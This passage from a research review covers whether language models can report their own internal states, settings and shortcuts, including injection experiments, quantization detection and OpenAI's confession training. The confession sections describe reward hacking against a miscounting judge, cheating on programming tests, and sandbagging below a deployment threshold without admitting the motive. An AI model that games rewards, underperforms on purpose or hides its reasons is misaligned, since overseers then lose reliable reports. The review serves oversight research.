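Lederman and Mahowald also found more false agreement in their controls than Lindsey did. With an injection at one layer and strength, Qwen agreed in 29% of coherent responses that the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore ran their later tests at settings where reports about the model itself were clearly more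 common. The effect persisted at those settings, but a researcher who tried only one layer and one question could easily mistake a tendency to agree for detection.

### A changed prompt or a changed activation

In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the reports can't show which of the two the model detects. *Can LLMs Introspect?* separates them by adding trials that leave the activations alone but use a prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

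When the models could report only an injection or no manipulation, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B largely reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also reported injections on the obsession trials. This isn't a serious failure, because an order to be obsessed with something is a kind of planted thought and the models had no better answer available. The researchers then added a third answer, for manipulation of the text. With three answers, Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen was strongly biased towards reporting no manipulation. Gemma-3-27B, which had also come close to Lindsey's pattern with two answers, failed with three.

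The paper concludes that the models may be detecting irregularity in general. Its example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations' size passes a threshold, which could detect injections reliably without representing its own state in any richer sense. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* responds that noticing an internal change still counts as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words.

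This dispute is partly about the meaning of a word. An alarm with an unknown cause is still useful to someone building a reporting channel, especially since the operator can read the prompt and rule out one possible cause. But the operator can't rely on the model to identify the cause correctly.

### Finding the altered sentence

Ely Hahami and colleagues proposed sentence localization in 2025 to avoid the bias in yes-or-no questions. The model reads several numbered sentences while the experimenter disturbs its activations on one of them, and then has to say which one. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used nine sentences, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They disturbed the activations by adding patterns four times as large as the model's typical activations. Half the patterns represented concepts and half were random.

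Rubin and colleagues studied OLMo 3 32B using published copies that its developers had saved throughout training. At each stage, they compared the model's answer with the prediction of a probe trained on its activations at the position where it would answer.

| Stage of training | Layer of injection | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
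| Finished base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

A probe could easily read the location from the activations long before the model could report it. Even when the weights were still random, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, because attention copies traces of the disturbance to later positions even in an untrained model. Rubin and colleagues argue that a model can therefore succeed at this task by picking up an obvious trace, without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

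The gap early in training is weak evidence, because the probe learned from 288 labelled examples while the model had none, and a model that has seen only 8.4 billion tokens may not be able to follow the question. The finished model gives a fairer comparison. With the injection at layer 6, the information was present, but the same model, answering the same question, usually failed to report it. The 89.6% is a best case, because the researchers picked the layer and strength at which the model's answers were most accurate.

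The probe beat the finished model at both layers, so the model has privileged access here by Aoki and colleagues' definition but not by Song and colleagues'.

Models can also locate disturbances that carry no meaning. Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues (2026) used Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers to the activations, and dropout, which sets some activations to zero. According to Rubin and colleagues, Fornasiere's team found that OLMo models learn to report the location of such disturbances during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Noise is arguably closer than an injected concept to what might happen to a deployed model, such as the reduced numerical precision that *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) examines.

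### What happens inside the model

Some of these objections would be weaker if researchers could trace how a disturbance becomes a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. It uses a transcoder, a separately trained approximation of part of a layer that breaks that part's activity into many features.

The researchers found that the model denies by default that a concept has been injected. A set of features called gates is most active when there is no injection, and it pushes the model to answer no. A much larger set of features in earlier layers, called evidence carriers, can suppress the gates. An injected concept activates some of these carriers. Different concepts activate different carriers, but the carriers act on the same gates.

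Interventions support this account. The model normally reported about 39.5% of injections, but only 10.1% when the researchers returned the top gates to their values from runs without an injection. The same change had a much smaller effect on how often the model named the concept when they made it begin its answer with a claim of detection, which fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection and naming are largely separate.

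The experiments are also evidence against some concepts being detected merely because their patterns happen to point towards "yes". If detection depended on a single direction in the activations, a pattern and its exact opposite could not both trigger it. But among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, the difference between the two patterns triggered a report both when added and when subtracted 23.3% of the time.

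The default denial comes from post-training. Gemma's base model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to distinguish the two cases appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In the researchers' own tests, training on such pairs brought the detection rate 14.4 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, while training on the preferred responses alone left it 13.5 points below.

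This seems to conflict with the finding that Rubin and colleagues' base model located the altered sentence well, but the difference is probably due to the tasks. Their model only had to identify which sentence had changed, while a yes-or-no question also requires the model to answer no when nothing has changed.

Training can also make models deny too often. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals and used a weaker injection, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, they trained a fixed pattern and added it to the model's activations on every run, which raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald saw signs of the same suppression. On many trials where their models denied an injection, the middle layers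 favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in runs without an injection, before the late layers reversed that preference.

A transcoder may not match what the model computes, and Macar and colleagues relied on another model to grade the answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids both problems by directly examining attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between positions, and by giving the model a fixed set of answers to choose from. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked positions, or nowhere, and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had to pick the position or answer "none".

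The models picked the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These rates overstate the models' general accuracy, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. The rate of false alarms varied greatly with how the positions were labeled. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

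A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. (Activity copied from these gate heads can prompt a report, whereas Macar and colleagues' gates work against one.) The researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models then named the position from the router heads' run in about 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%.

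The study also compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. The disturbances differed little in size and more in how well they lined up with what the gate heads respond to. This weakens the simplest threshold explanation, in which the model reports any sufficiently large change. A control in which random patterns of the same size left accuracy below chance also weakens it. Still, Rubin and colleagues found that OLMo located random patterns injected at layer 6 in 32.6% of trials, so size or general oddity may be enough for a model to locate a change in some settings.

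None of this work traces a report about a state that the model would have had without the experiment. Atkinson and colleagues come closer, because they studied preferences that a model had acquired in training. As described earlier, models that reported their preferences more accurately had more overlap between the components they used to choose and those they used to report.

Their further experiments suggest why accurate reports appeared late in training. In the accurate models, choosing and reporting both depended most on components in layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. A preference stored in layer 49 may come too late for the components that report it to use. In a smaller model that had failed to report its preferences, restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much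 more accurate.

A state's position in the network may therefore determine whether a model can report it, which would also fit the difference Rubin and colleagues found between layers 0 and 6. For a single model, however, Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity between the components used for choosing and reporting as good evidence that a report is accurate, but low similarity as only weak evidence that it is not, because the two groups overlapped.

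### Ratings in ordinary conversation

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested reports of states that researchers had not injected. They had Llama-3.2-3B hold 40 everyday conversations of ten turns each, with another model playing the user. At each turn, in a separate copy of the conversation, they asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared each rating with a probe's reading of the model's activations during its previous reply, before it saw the rating question.

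The digits the model wrote were nearly useless because it used an average of only 1.1 to 3.9 different values, depending on the state. Martorell and Bianchi therefore used a probability-weighted average of the digits, like the one described earlier for stated confidence. The rank correlations between these averages and the probe's readings were 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Random directions in the activations gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17.

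Larger models did better on only some measures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlations for wellbeing and interest rose to 0.93 and 0.96, but the one for impulsivity fell to about zero and the one for focus was slightly negative. The low correlations may be partly due to the probes, which the researchers had tuned on the 3B model.

A high correlation doesn't show that the model consulted its activations, because the model can also read the conversation, and anyone reading the same replies might judge that the assistant sounded interested. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found this problem in an earlier study by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input words, before the model's layers had processed them, did as well as the models or better. When the labels came from an arbitrary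 direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label.

It is also uncertain what Martorell and Bianchi's probes measure. They built each one from replies the model wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad, so the probes may partly measure tone.

To test for a causal link, the researchers pushed the activations towards one end of each scale, and the ratings moved in the expected direction for all four states. This test uses an artificial disturbance and has the same weakness as correct naming in the injection experiments, because a push towards "happy" may raise the rating directly, without the model representing its own state. The ratings could still help an operator monitor a conversation, but only if the operator can read the digit probabilities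 and has checked each state separately.

### What a detected injection implies about ordinary reports

The injection experiments show, as conversation alone could not, that some self-reports depend on activations through a path that doesn't run through the text. It is therefore wrong to dismiss every self-report as an imitation of how people talk about themselves.

A model that detects every injected concept might still be wrong about why it rejected a loan application. The evidence suggests that models detect injected concepts mainly because they don't fit the context. The considerations behind a normal answer do fit the context, so a mechanism that responds to irregularity would not detect them, however well it worked. A model's claims about the reasons for its ordinary answers therefore need to be tested separately.

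A correct detection confirms only part of the model's response. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey notes that the model may invent such details. Researchers can check only the detection and the name of the concept, and a reader can't tell from the wording which parts of the response are grounded.

Denials of tampering are the weakest evidence. Suppose someone has tampered with 1 in 100 runs, and the model catches 20% of these, as Opus 4.1 did under the best conditions. A denial then lowers the chance of tampering only from 1% to about 0.8%. A positive report is conclusive only if false alarms never happen, and seeing none in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. At a 3% rate, only about 6% of positive reports would be correct. Before using these reports as an alarm, an operator would have to run thousands of trials without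 an injection to measure the false-alarm rate.

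## Checking reports of operating conditions

Operators often change a model's temperature, tools, token budget and numerical precision, while few people outside a laboratory inject concepts into one. A model's report about these settings is easy to check against the configuration, but it is harder to tell how the model arrived at a correct report. It may have read the fact in its prompt, inferred it from its own output, or detected a difference in its computation.

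An experimenter can separate these cases by changing one thing at a time. If the model copies the fact from its prompt, a false statement in the prompt will produce a false report. If it infers the fact from its output, the report will follow the style of the text even when that style is typical of a different setting, and an outsider who reads the same text should be equally accurate. As with injected concepts, a report shows access to the computation only if it changes with the setting while the text stays the same.

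### Conditions written in the prompt

OpenAI (2025) publishes the message format for gpt-oss, its family of open models. Each conversation opens with a system message that gives the current date and the model's identity, knowledge cutoff, reasoning effort and built-in tools. A model that reports the date has almost certainly copied it from this message, and will be wrong if the software filled in the wrong date. The standard identity line identifies the model as ChatGPT, so gpt-oss would probably give that name even when a company runs it on its own machines. But the operator sets the reasoning effort by editing its line in the message, so a model that copies that line reports the true setting.

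Models from the same company can differ in whether they are told their remaining token budget. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are told at the start that they have 200,000 tokens, and after each tool call how many they have used and how many remain. No other Claude model gets these messages. For some other models, developers can turn on a feature that gives the model a running countdown of the tokens left for a task, as Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes. Without either, a model asked about its remaining budget has to guess from the length of the conversation. Developers don't need to rely on that guess, because every response includes a count of the tokens it used.

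### Temperature

Temperature is a cleaner test of inference, because the program applies it after the last layer and the model can't detect it directly. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, and it usually denied having one. When they told it that it was a language model with a temperature setting, it sometimes gave an estimate and sometimes still denied having one. It did better when it first had to write a short sentence about elephants. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and judged its temperature to be low. At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and judged its temperature to be high.

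They contrast the temperature report with Gemini Pro 1.5's description of its creative process when asked to write a poem. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do, and they treat the whole description as an imitation of what human writers say. The temperature report meets their lightweight definition of introspection because the setting affected the style that the model reasoned about. They did not measure how often the temperature reports were right, and they chose Gemini Pro 1.0 for them because its text varied more with temperature than the newer version's did.

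Song and colleagues varied the style of the text independently of the temperature. They asked four GPT and Gemini models for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or a sentence in no specified style, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Three of the four also reported a high temperature more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

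The researchers then had all four models judge the sentences written at 0.5 or below and at 1.5 or above, using the prompt and the sentence. Accuracy was no better than chance, and a model judged its own sentences no better than a different model did.

The prompts partly explain the chance-level accuracy. A judge that always answers "high" for crazy sentences and "low" for factual ones will be right about half the time on each kind, because half the sentences of each kind came from each end of the scale. The models might have done better on neutral prompts alone. But the writer had all the information the outsider had and judged no better for having produced the sentence, so there is no sign of privileged access. The experiment also shows how easily a user could change the report by accident when asking for a wild story.

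An outsider can do much better by calculation. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, runs a finished text through a model to get the logits at each step, then finds the temperature T at which

Σᵢ uᵢ(chosen) = Σᵢ E[uᵢ | T]

The left side adds up the logits of the tokens in the text. The right side is the total expected if the program had sampled at temperature T. In the earlier example of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for", the chosen word has an expected logit of 1.00 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.80 at 1 and 0.47 at 10. If the logits of the chosen words averaged 0.80 over many such choices, the estimated temperature would be about 1.

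Mikhaylovskiy tested this on 200-token texts from small and medium-sized open models. When the same model wrote and analysed the text, the estimate was usually close to the true setting. It was unreliable at very low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text, and, for unexplained reasons, at high ones. A related model often worked nearly as well, but some unrelated pairs gave estimates with almost no connection to the true setting. A long enough text therefore contains the information, though a single sentence about elephants may be too short to reveal it.

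Researchers can't repeat these experiments on many current models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 205 models, 33 of which offer no control over temperature, including the GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward.

### Precision

The precision of a model's weights does affect its activations, so the model could in principle detect it. Developers usually release the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, with 16 bits each. Quantization stores them in 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory but can lower the quality of the answers. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata asked in *Anosognosia in LLMs* whether quantized models can tell that they are quantized. Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairment.

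The researchers quantized four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using three methods. Round-to-nearest rounds each weight, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to limit the resulting error. They then asked each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had, using 240 variants of the questions with the answer options in different orders.

The answers barely differed between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and even the 16-bit models did not describe themselves reliably. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. The 4-bit results also varied widely with the quantization method, and Izawa and colleagues attribute the shifts to general damage rather than self-knowledge. Showing the models one of their earlier responses did not consistently improve the results.

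To find out whether there was anything to detect, the researchers trained probes to tell 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart. With identical prompts, a probe on the activations at the last token was at chance (33%) before the first quantized layer and almost perfect immediately after it. Accuracy fell in the final third of the layers but stayed above 80%. Accuracy based only on the size of the activations never exceeded about 60%, so most of the information was in their direction.

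The generated text contained far less information. The researchers fed responses from all three versions into the 16-bit model and trained a probe on the resulting activations, which was right just under 40% of the time. For Gemma-3-27B, it recognised 47.6% of the 4-bit texts but only 29.8% of the 8-bit ones. Training the 16-bit model itself to judge the texts helped only when it could compare them:

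| Task after training | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Name the precision behind one text | about 38% | 33% |
| Pick which of two texts came from a given precision | about 61% | 50% |
| Pick which of three texts came from a given precision | about 60% | 33% |

In the three-text task, the models identified the 4-bit text more than 85% of the time but confused the other two. A person who sees a single answer from an 8-bit model therefore has almost no chance of telling that it came from an 8-bit model, and neither does the model itself if it relies on the text.

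Models can sometimes notice an injected concept, probably because it doesn't fit the context. But quantization affects every position in the text, so the model may have no undisturbed part to compare with. The experiments also had reasoning switched off and included no model above 32 billion parameters, so a larger model that could reason before answering might do better.

### Teaching a model to report its precision

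Izawa and colleagues next trained the models to use the signal. They added a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed, and shared one adapter among the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model. All three versions saw the same text and had to report their own bit-width, so they could succeed only by using differences in their activations. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, including on 20 question templates not used in training.

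By the standards set out earlier, these reports are grounded, since the text was the same and only the weights differed. But the models' ability to report their precision depended heavily on how the weights had been quantized. The training used GPTQ, which divides the weights into groups, in this case of 128, and rounds each group on its own scale. Changing the group size made the reports much less accurate, and 8-bit models quantized with AWQ or round-to-nearest all reported 16 bits. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem.

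The models also had not learned to connect their bit-width with being quantized. After training, the 8-bit and 4-bit versions claimed more often to be quantized or abnormal, but so did the 16-bit versions. Training made the models too brief in ordinary conversation and slightly less accurate on benchmarks.

Such an adapter could easily mislead an operator. It would pass every test on the versions its developer had prepared, but report 16 bits for a model quantized another way. The near-perfect probe has a similar limitation, because the researchers trained it on GPTQ with a single group size. Testing either one requires quantization methods that were absent from training.

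### Where the facts should come from

Facts about operating conditions should come from the serving software, the program that loads the weights and runs the model. It can't use the weights without information about their format, and it also applies the temperature and counts the tokens. If users need to ask the assistant about these facts, the software can include them in the prompt, but the assistant's answers will then be only as accurate as that text.

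The record should contain the settings the software applied, which may differ from the ones the developer requested. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* notes that some models accept a temperature setting and silently ignore it. The developer's configuration file would then list a temperature the model didn't use.

This rule doesn't help a customer who rents a model through an API (an interface for sending requests to a provider's servers) and can't inspect the serving software. Providers can also miss problems. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

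### Checking a served model from outside

Customers can check for changes themselves if the API returns logprobs. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record the logprobs of the most probable candidates. Identical requests give slightly different values, because servers process requests in batches and on different chips. A customer therefore has to compare averages over several requests:

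S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

Here āᵢ is the average logprob of token i in each period and n is the number of tokens. The method tests whether S is larger than chance would produce by mixing the responses from both periods, splitting them at random many times and recalculating S for each split. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least as large as the observed S, the model has very probably changed.

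The tests covered 290 versions of five open models, altered by fine-tuning, pruning or added noise. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example, though not reliably when the fine-tuning used LoRA, which changes the weights much less. Its overall AUROC, here the chance that S is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, was 0.915. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. At GPT-4.1 prices, however, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with logprobs and $332 with the algebra questions. The tests did not include quantization, which would probably be easier to detect than one step of fine-tuning because it alters weights throughout the model.

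Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They used a much stricter threshold than in the laboratory, so they may have missed small changes, and they had no record of actual changes to check their findings against. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, although one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

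Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the logprobs needed for this check, and Google has since withdrawn them from its newer models. A provider could also evade the check by recognising the monitoring requests and answering them from an unchanged copy of the model.

A later method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the output tokens. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At a temperature of zero, the model alternates between them, and a tiny change to the weights can break the tie and leave only one. Three samples from an unchanged two-way tie would all agree a quarter of the time, so the method combines results from five prompts. In the laboratory, it reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints.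 In a separate trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, they detected eight changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model. The method relies on a low temperature, so it would probably work poorly on models that don't let the customer set the temperature.

Both methods detect changes from an earlier baseline, so they won't reveal that a provider quantized the model before the customer's first request. They also can't show whether a change came from a new model, a new chip or a software update. A customer who gets an alarm should repeat any calibration tests.

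## Improving reports by training, or reading the state with added tools

Most of the self-reports described so far came from models that nobody had trained to report on themselves accurately. A developer can try to get more accurate reports by rewarding them during training, or by building a tool that turns the model's activations into words. Both approaches need a way to score reports during training, and many of their failures come from what the score doesn't measure.

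### Why a Brier penalty teaches honest confidence

Confidence is the easiest report to train, because an answer key supplies the score. Suppose a model is right with probability p on some kind of question and states confidence c. Its expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

= (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is smallest when c equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 90% and 0.30 if it states 100%.

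Other penalties look as reasonable but train models to be overconfident. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. Training would then push it to state 100% for any answer that was more likely to be right than wrong.

### From a penalty to a training method

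The Brier score takes a number, but a language model produces probabilities for many possible confidence tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, therefore average the penalty over those tokens:

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ (y − i/N)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, N is the top of the scale (100 for percentages), and qᵢ is the probability the model assigns to confidence token i. If the answer is wrong, a high probability on "90" produces a large loss, and training shifts probability towards lower numbers. Training shifts it towards higher numbers if the answer is right. Over many questions on which the model is right 70% of the time, "70" has the lowest average loss, so the loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on that token.

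The method needs no target confidence for any question. The model answers each question once, a grader marks the answer, and the loss uses that mark to train the model's confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions in four minutes using four graphics processors. An earlier method, SaySelf, sampled 100 responses per question to work out a target and took two hours to train.

They trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other datasets. The averages over all five were:

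| Model | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 56.7% → 56.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 53.9% → 53.3% |

AUROC improved along with calibration, so the training did more than lower every confidence score. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The drops were mostly small, but all three models lost between 3 and 6 percentage points on StrategyQA, where the model has to work out the reasoning steps itself.

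The gains also depended on the training questions. Training on HotpotQA cut Llama's ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, but only from 0.19 to 0.13 on school mathematics. Training on the mathematics questions lowered it to 0.08 on mathematics, but only to 0.23 on HotpotQA. Qwen still had an ECE of 0.42 on HotpotQA after training on it, so the proof about the lowest possible loss doesn't guarantee that training will reach that loss. A builder should train on questions from the real task and shouldn't expect the calibration to last if the task changes.

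Collecting enough graded answers can be expensive. In *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*, Ni, Bi and colleagues reduce the cost by training the model in two stages. The model first learns to state how consistent its repeated answers are, which requires no answer key, and then learns to adjust that figure using graded answers.

### Putting calibration into the reward

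Reinforcement learning can train the answer and the confidence together. The model writes complete responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward for a question with a known answer is simply y, which favours a guess over an admission of doubt and ignores whatever confidence the model states. Subtracting a Brier penalty gives

reward = y − λ(y − c)²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1 and an honest c, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². It rises with p, so the model still gains by answering better.

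If calibration is weighted too heavily, the model can earn more reward by answering hard questions wrong on purpose. Suppose it has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. With λ = 2, an honest attempt reported at 30% confidence earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% confidence earns 0. The model's calibration on such questions would be perfect, so a builder who trains this way has to track accuracy alongside ECE.

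### Confessions

Answer keys don't help much in detecting whether a model took a shortcut, since a shortcut can produce an answer that looks right. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to admit shortcuts. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

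The reward model has no ground truth about whether the model cheated, so it could sometimes accept a false denial. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, use an example to explain why they still expect honest confessions to earn more reward. On a hard programming task, an honest solution might have a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed half the time, but an admission can point to the exact line where the trick is, which is easy to check. Admitting the trick earns more reward on average as long as the reward model accepts admissions more than half the time.

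In one OpenAI experiment that fits this account, the model had to write text in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to label sentences of other lengths "(12)" or "(18)", and the judge missed more and more of the failures. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet these improved until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

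The best-known result is easier to misread. Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI puts the average rate of "false negatives" at 4.4%. This is the chance that the model misbehaves and then doesn't confess, counted over all runs, including those in which it behaved well. It doesn't mean that the model confesses to 95.6% of its misdeeds. The confession rate among misdeeds depends on how often the model misbehaves:

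false negatives = rate of misbehaviour × (1 − confession rate)

If the model misbehaved in 40% of runs, the 4.4% figure would imply that it confessed in 89% of those runs. If it misbehaved in 10% of runs, the confession rate would be 56%, and if it misbehaved in 5%, only 12%. An operator deciding whether to trust a confession that reports no misbehaviour needs the confession rate for each kind of misbehaviour. The near-100% figure is a confession rate, but it covers only miscounted words.

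Confessions usually fail because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't detect its mistake. They are therefore a better check on deliberate shortcuts than on ordinary errors.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little. When it had misbehaved, the model before training often discussed the behaviour but said it was unsure whether it had happened, while the trained model more often listed it as a failure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In that test, the model is told that a model scoring above 50% will not be deployed. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

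It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest or only more thorough. The evaluations tempted the model to misbehave in its answer, but gave it no obvious reason to lie about this afterwards. Even before the training, the model confessed fairly well, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions among its errors. If there was little lying to begin with, training can't have removed much. The shift from "unsure" to a clear admission fits with the model having learned to check its work more carefully, which is useful but may not help with a model that deliberately conceals its misbehavior.

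The word-count experiment is better evidence for honesty, because nobody had told the model to deceive the judge. But OpenAI didn't repeat it without the confession training, so it can't show how honest the confessions would have been without that training. A stronger test would start with a model that lies when someone asks about its conduct. It would also make the same request in an ordinary follow-up question, to see whether the separate channel matters.

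### Training explanations to name what mattered

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses its rule for planted factors as a training reward. In one example, a model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then insert "secretly" before "stayed late". If the model now answers that Jordan wanted the credit, its explanation scores 1 for mentioning "secretly" and 0 for leaving it out. If the answer stays the same, the scores are reversed. In half the training examples, the insertion changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned it would get only half the possible reward.

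Before training, what changed the models' answers had almost no correlation with what their explanations mentioned. After training, the correlation for inserted words was 0.54 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 in Qwen3-8B. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it was 0.66 and 0.61. The researchers also fine-tuned models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models learned to do this quite well, but their explanations still tended to state that the word had made no difference.

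The skill carried over to new datasets better than to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.18 on hints, and Qwen showed no transfer to hints. Training on hints didn't carry over to inserted words in either model. A developer who trained a model this way on hints couldn't assume it would disclose its use of a retrieved document.

The researchers labelled which insertions changed the original model's answers and kept those labels while training changed the model. Some of the improvement could come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels. The researchers also didn't measure whether the models got worse at answering the questions. The explanations became shorter, especially when the model detected no influence, which avoids false mentions but gives readers less information.

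### Training a model to locate a disturbance

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) apply the same idea to reports of internal states in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*. They train models on the sentence-localization task described earlier, using ten sentences. The correct answer is known exactly because the experimenter chose where to inject.

Averaged over injection layers and strengths, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 9.6%, about what guessing would give, to 60.6% after training. Larger models gained less, with the 3B version rising from 14.4% to 34.7% and an 8B model from 16.8% to 28.3%. The training also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, from 49.1% to 46.7% for the 1B model and from 69.6% to 67.7% for the 8B model.

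Hahami and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task they hadn't trained the models to do. The 1B model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they present as evidence of a general ability. But guessing gives 50%, so most of the gain only brought the model up to chance, and it ended barely above that. At the best combination of layer and strengths, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the training did transfer to this task, but only under certain conditions.

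The models seem to have learned to recognise only the kind of disturbance used in their training. The 1B model reached 60.6% when the researchers varied the injection layer during training, but only 28.2% when they always injected at layer 3. It reached 14.9% when they trained it on random noise instead of concept patterns. The adapter that reported a model's precision similarly failed on quantization methods that weren't in its training.

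Hahami and colleagues also measured the yes-or-no bias that this task avoids. In Llama-3.1-8B, an injection shifted the model's answers towards "yes" by the same amount when it was asked whether it detected a thought as when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

### Models that explain another model's computations

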